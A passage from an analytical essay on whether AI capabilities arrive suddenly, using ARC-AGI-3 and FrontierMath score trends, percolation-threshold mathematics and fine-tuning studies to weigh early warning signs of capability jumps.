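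ARC-AGI-3, a test made of interactive environments that people can solve completely, looks very different. The scores in the table come from three ARC Prize Foundation publications: *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April), *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The last column gives the log-odds, ln(score/(1 − score)).

| Date in 2026 | Best model | Score | Log-odds |
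|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.3 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.8 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

The log-odds rose by 5.8 in total, almost exactly the change needed to go from 5% to 95%. This happened in under six months, a period in which the Epoch index would have risen by about 7 points at its usual rate. Yet the log-odds rose by roughly 1 a month both before and after July. Three data points are far too few to establish a curve, but they are compatible with steady improvement that looks sudden because the score follows an S-shaped curve.

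FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took longer. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. However, Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 between those dates. An index that averages over such tests can rise steadily even if each test has a steep stretch at a different time. The quantization model predicts this pattern, but many other models would too.

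None of these series varies scale alone. Successive models come from different developers and differ in data and training methods as well as size, and each point is a single model, so the results give no success-rate curve. Scores also depend on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with a version that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing context. The difference is 6.4 in log-odds, more than all the progress since March.

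Designers of new benchmarks also tend to choose tasks that current models fail, so scores start near zero and there is no earlier trend to compare a rise with. A fast rise from 0.50% is surprising mainly to people who expected the benchmark to stay difficult for longer.

### Warning signs

Percolation gives advance notice. Below the threshold, a random skill has c neighbours on average, these lead to c² more, and so on, so the mean size of the cluster around a skill is

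1 + c + c² + … = 1/(1 − c).

The formula gives 2 at c = 0.5, 10 at c = 0.9 and 100 at c = 0.99. It assumes an unlimited number of skills, and in a graph of 1,000 skills the clusters at c = 0.99 are much smaller than 100.

The reciprocal of the mean size is 1 − c, so it falls in a straight line as c rises and reaches zero at the threshold. Someone who measured mean sizes of 2 at c = 0.5 and 4 at c = 0.75 could extend the line to find the threshold at c = 1 without taking measurements near it. The same formula gives the total number of neutrons in a reactor below the critical point. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* emphasizes that Fermi could calculate the effect of the next layer.

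An ordinary benchmark would probably miss these growing clusters. With a million skills and c = 0.9, two randomly chosen skills have a 1 in 100,000 chance of belonging to the same cluster. A better test would start from one skill the model has and count how many others the model can combine with it. Researchers also lack the list of skills and the measure of c that they would need to apply the formula to language models.

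Other transitions give different warning signs, or none. In Liao and colleagues' peeling model, with four skills per text, the learner knows 15% of the skills at 1.2 texts per skill, 22% at 1.4 and 30% just before the jump at 1.47. This acceleration gives a brief warning of the jump. The size of a 3-core gives no warning, because a large random graph has no 3-core just below the threshold.

Trained networks do show some precursors, such as the early successes of a few seeds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. If 10% of runs succeed, though, a laboratory that trains one model has a 90% chance of missing the precursor, and ten runs would all fail 35% of the time. Smoother measures of performance can also reveal progress that a strict pass mark hides.

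Fine-tuning may be the most practical probe. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned language models that were too weak to do a task from a prompt alone. Fine-tuning made the capability appear in less capable models, and more fine-tuning data made it appear in even weaker ones. By extrapolating this shift, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the capability. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that gives up to about 11 months' notice. But fine-tuning also teaches the model, so an early success doesn't prove that the model already had the skill in some hidden form, and no evidence links the effect to growing clusters.

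Michaud and colleagues propose looking at the training data instead. In their model, anyone who could estimate how often a skill helps with prediction could forecast when a network will learn it. That would work only for skills that arrive through more training. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that long after a model is trained, researchers can find simple techniques that greatly improve it on certain tasks. Such a jump involves no threshold in scale, and measuring clusters would not have predicted it.

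### If an assumption fails

A sharp threshold theorem guarantees a sharp threshold if its assumptions hold, but if one of them fails, the threshold may be either sharp or coarse. For example, dependence between skills can either widen the threshold window or make progress more abrupt.

Someone who gives each of the argument's six claims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the full argument about a 26% chance. Progress could still be sudden if the argument fails, because feedback, a new training method or a technique discovered after training could each cause a jump without a random graph, so the remaining 74% is not the probability of gradual progress.

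Showing that a capability will arrive gradually therefore requires separate evidence, such as a success-rate curve that stays wide as the task grows or proof that the capability never needs more than a few components at once.
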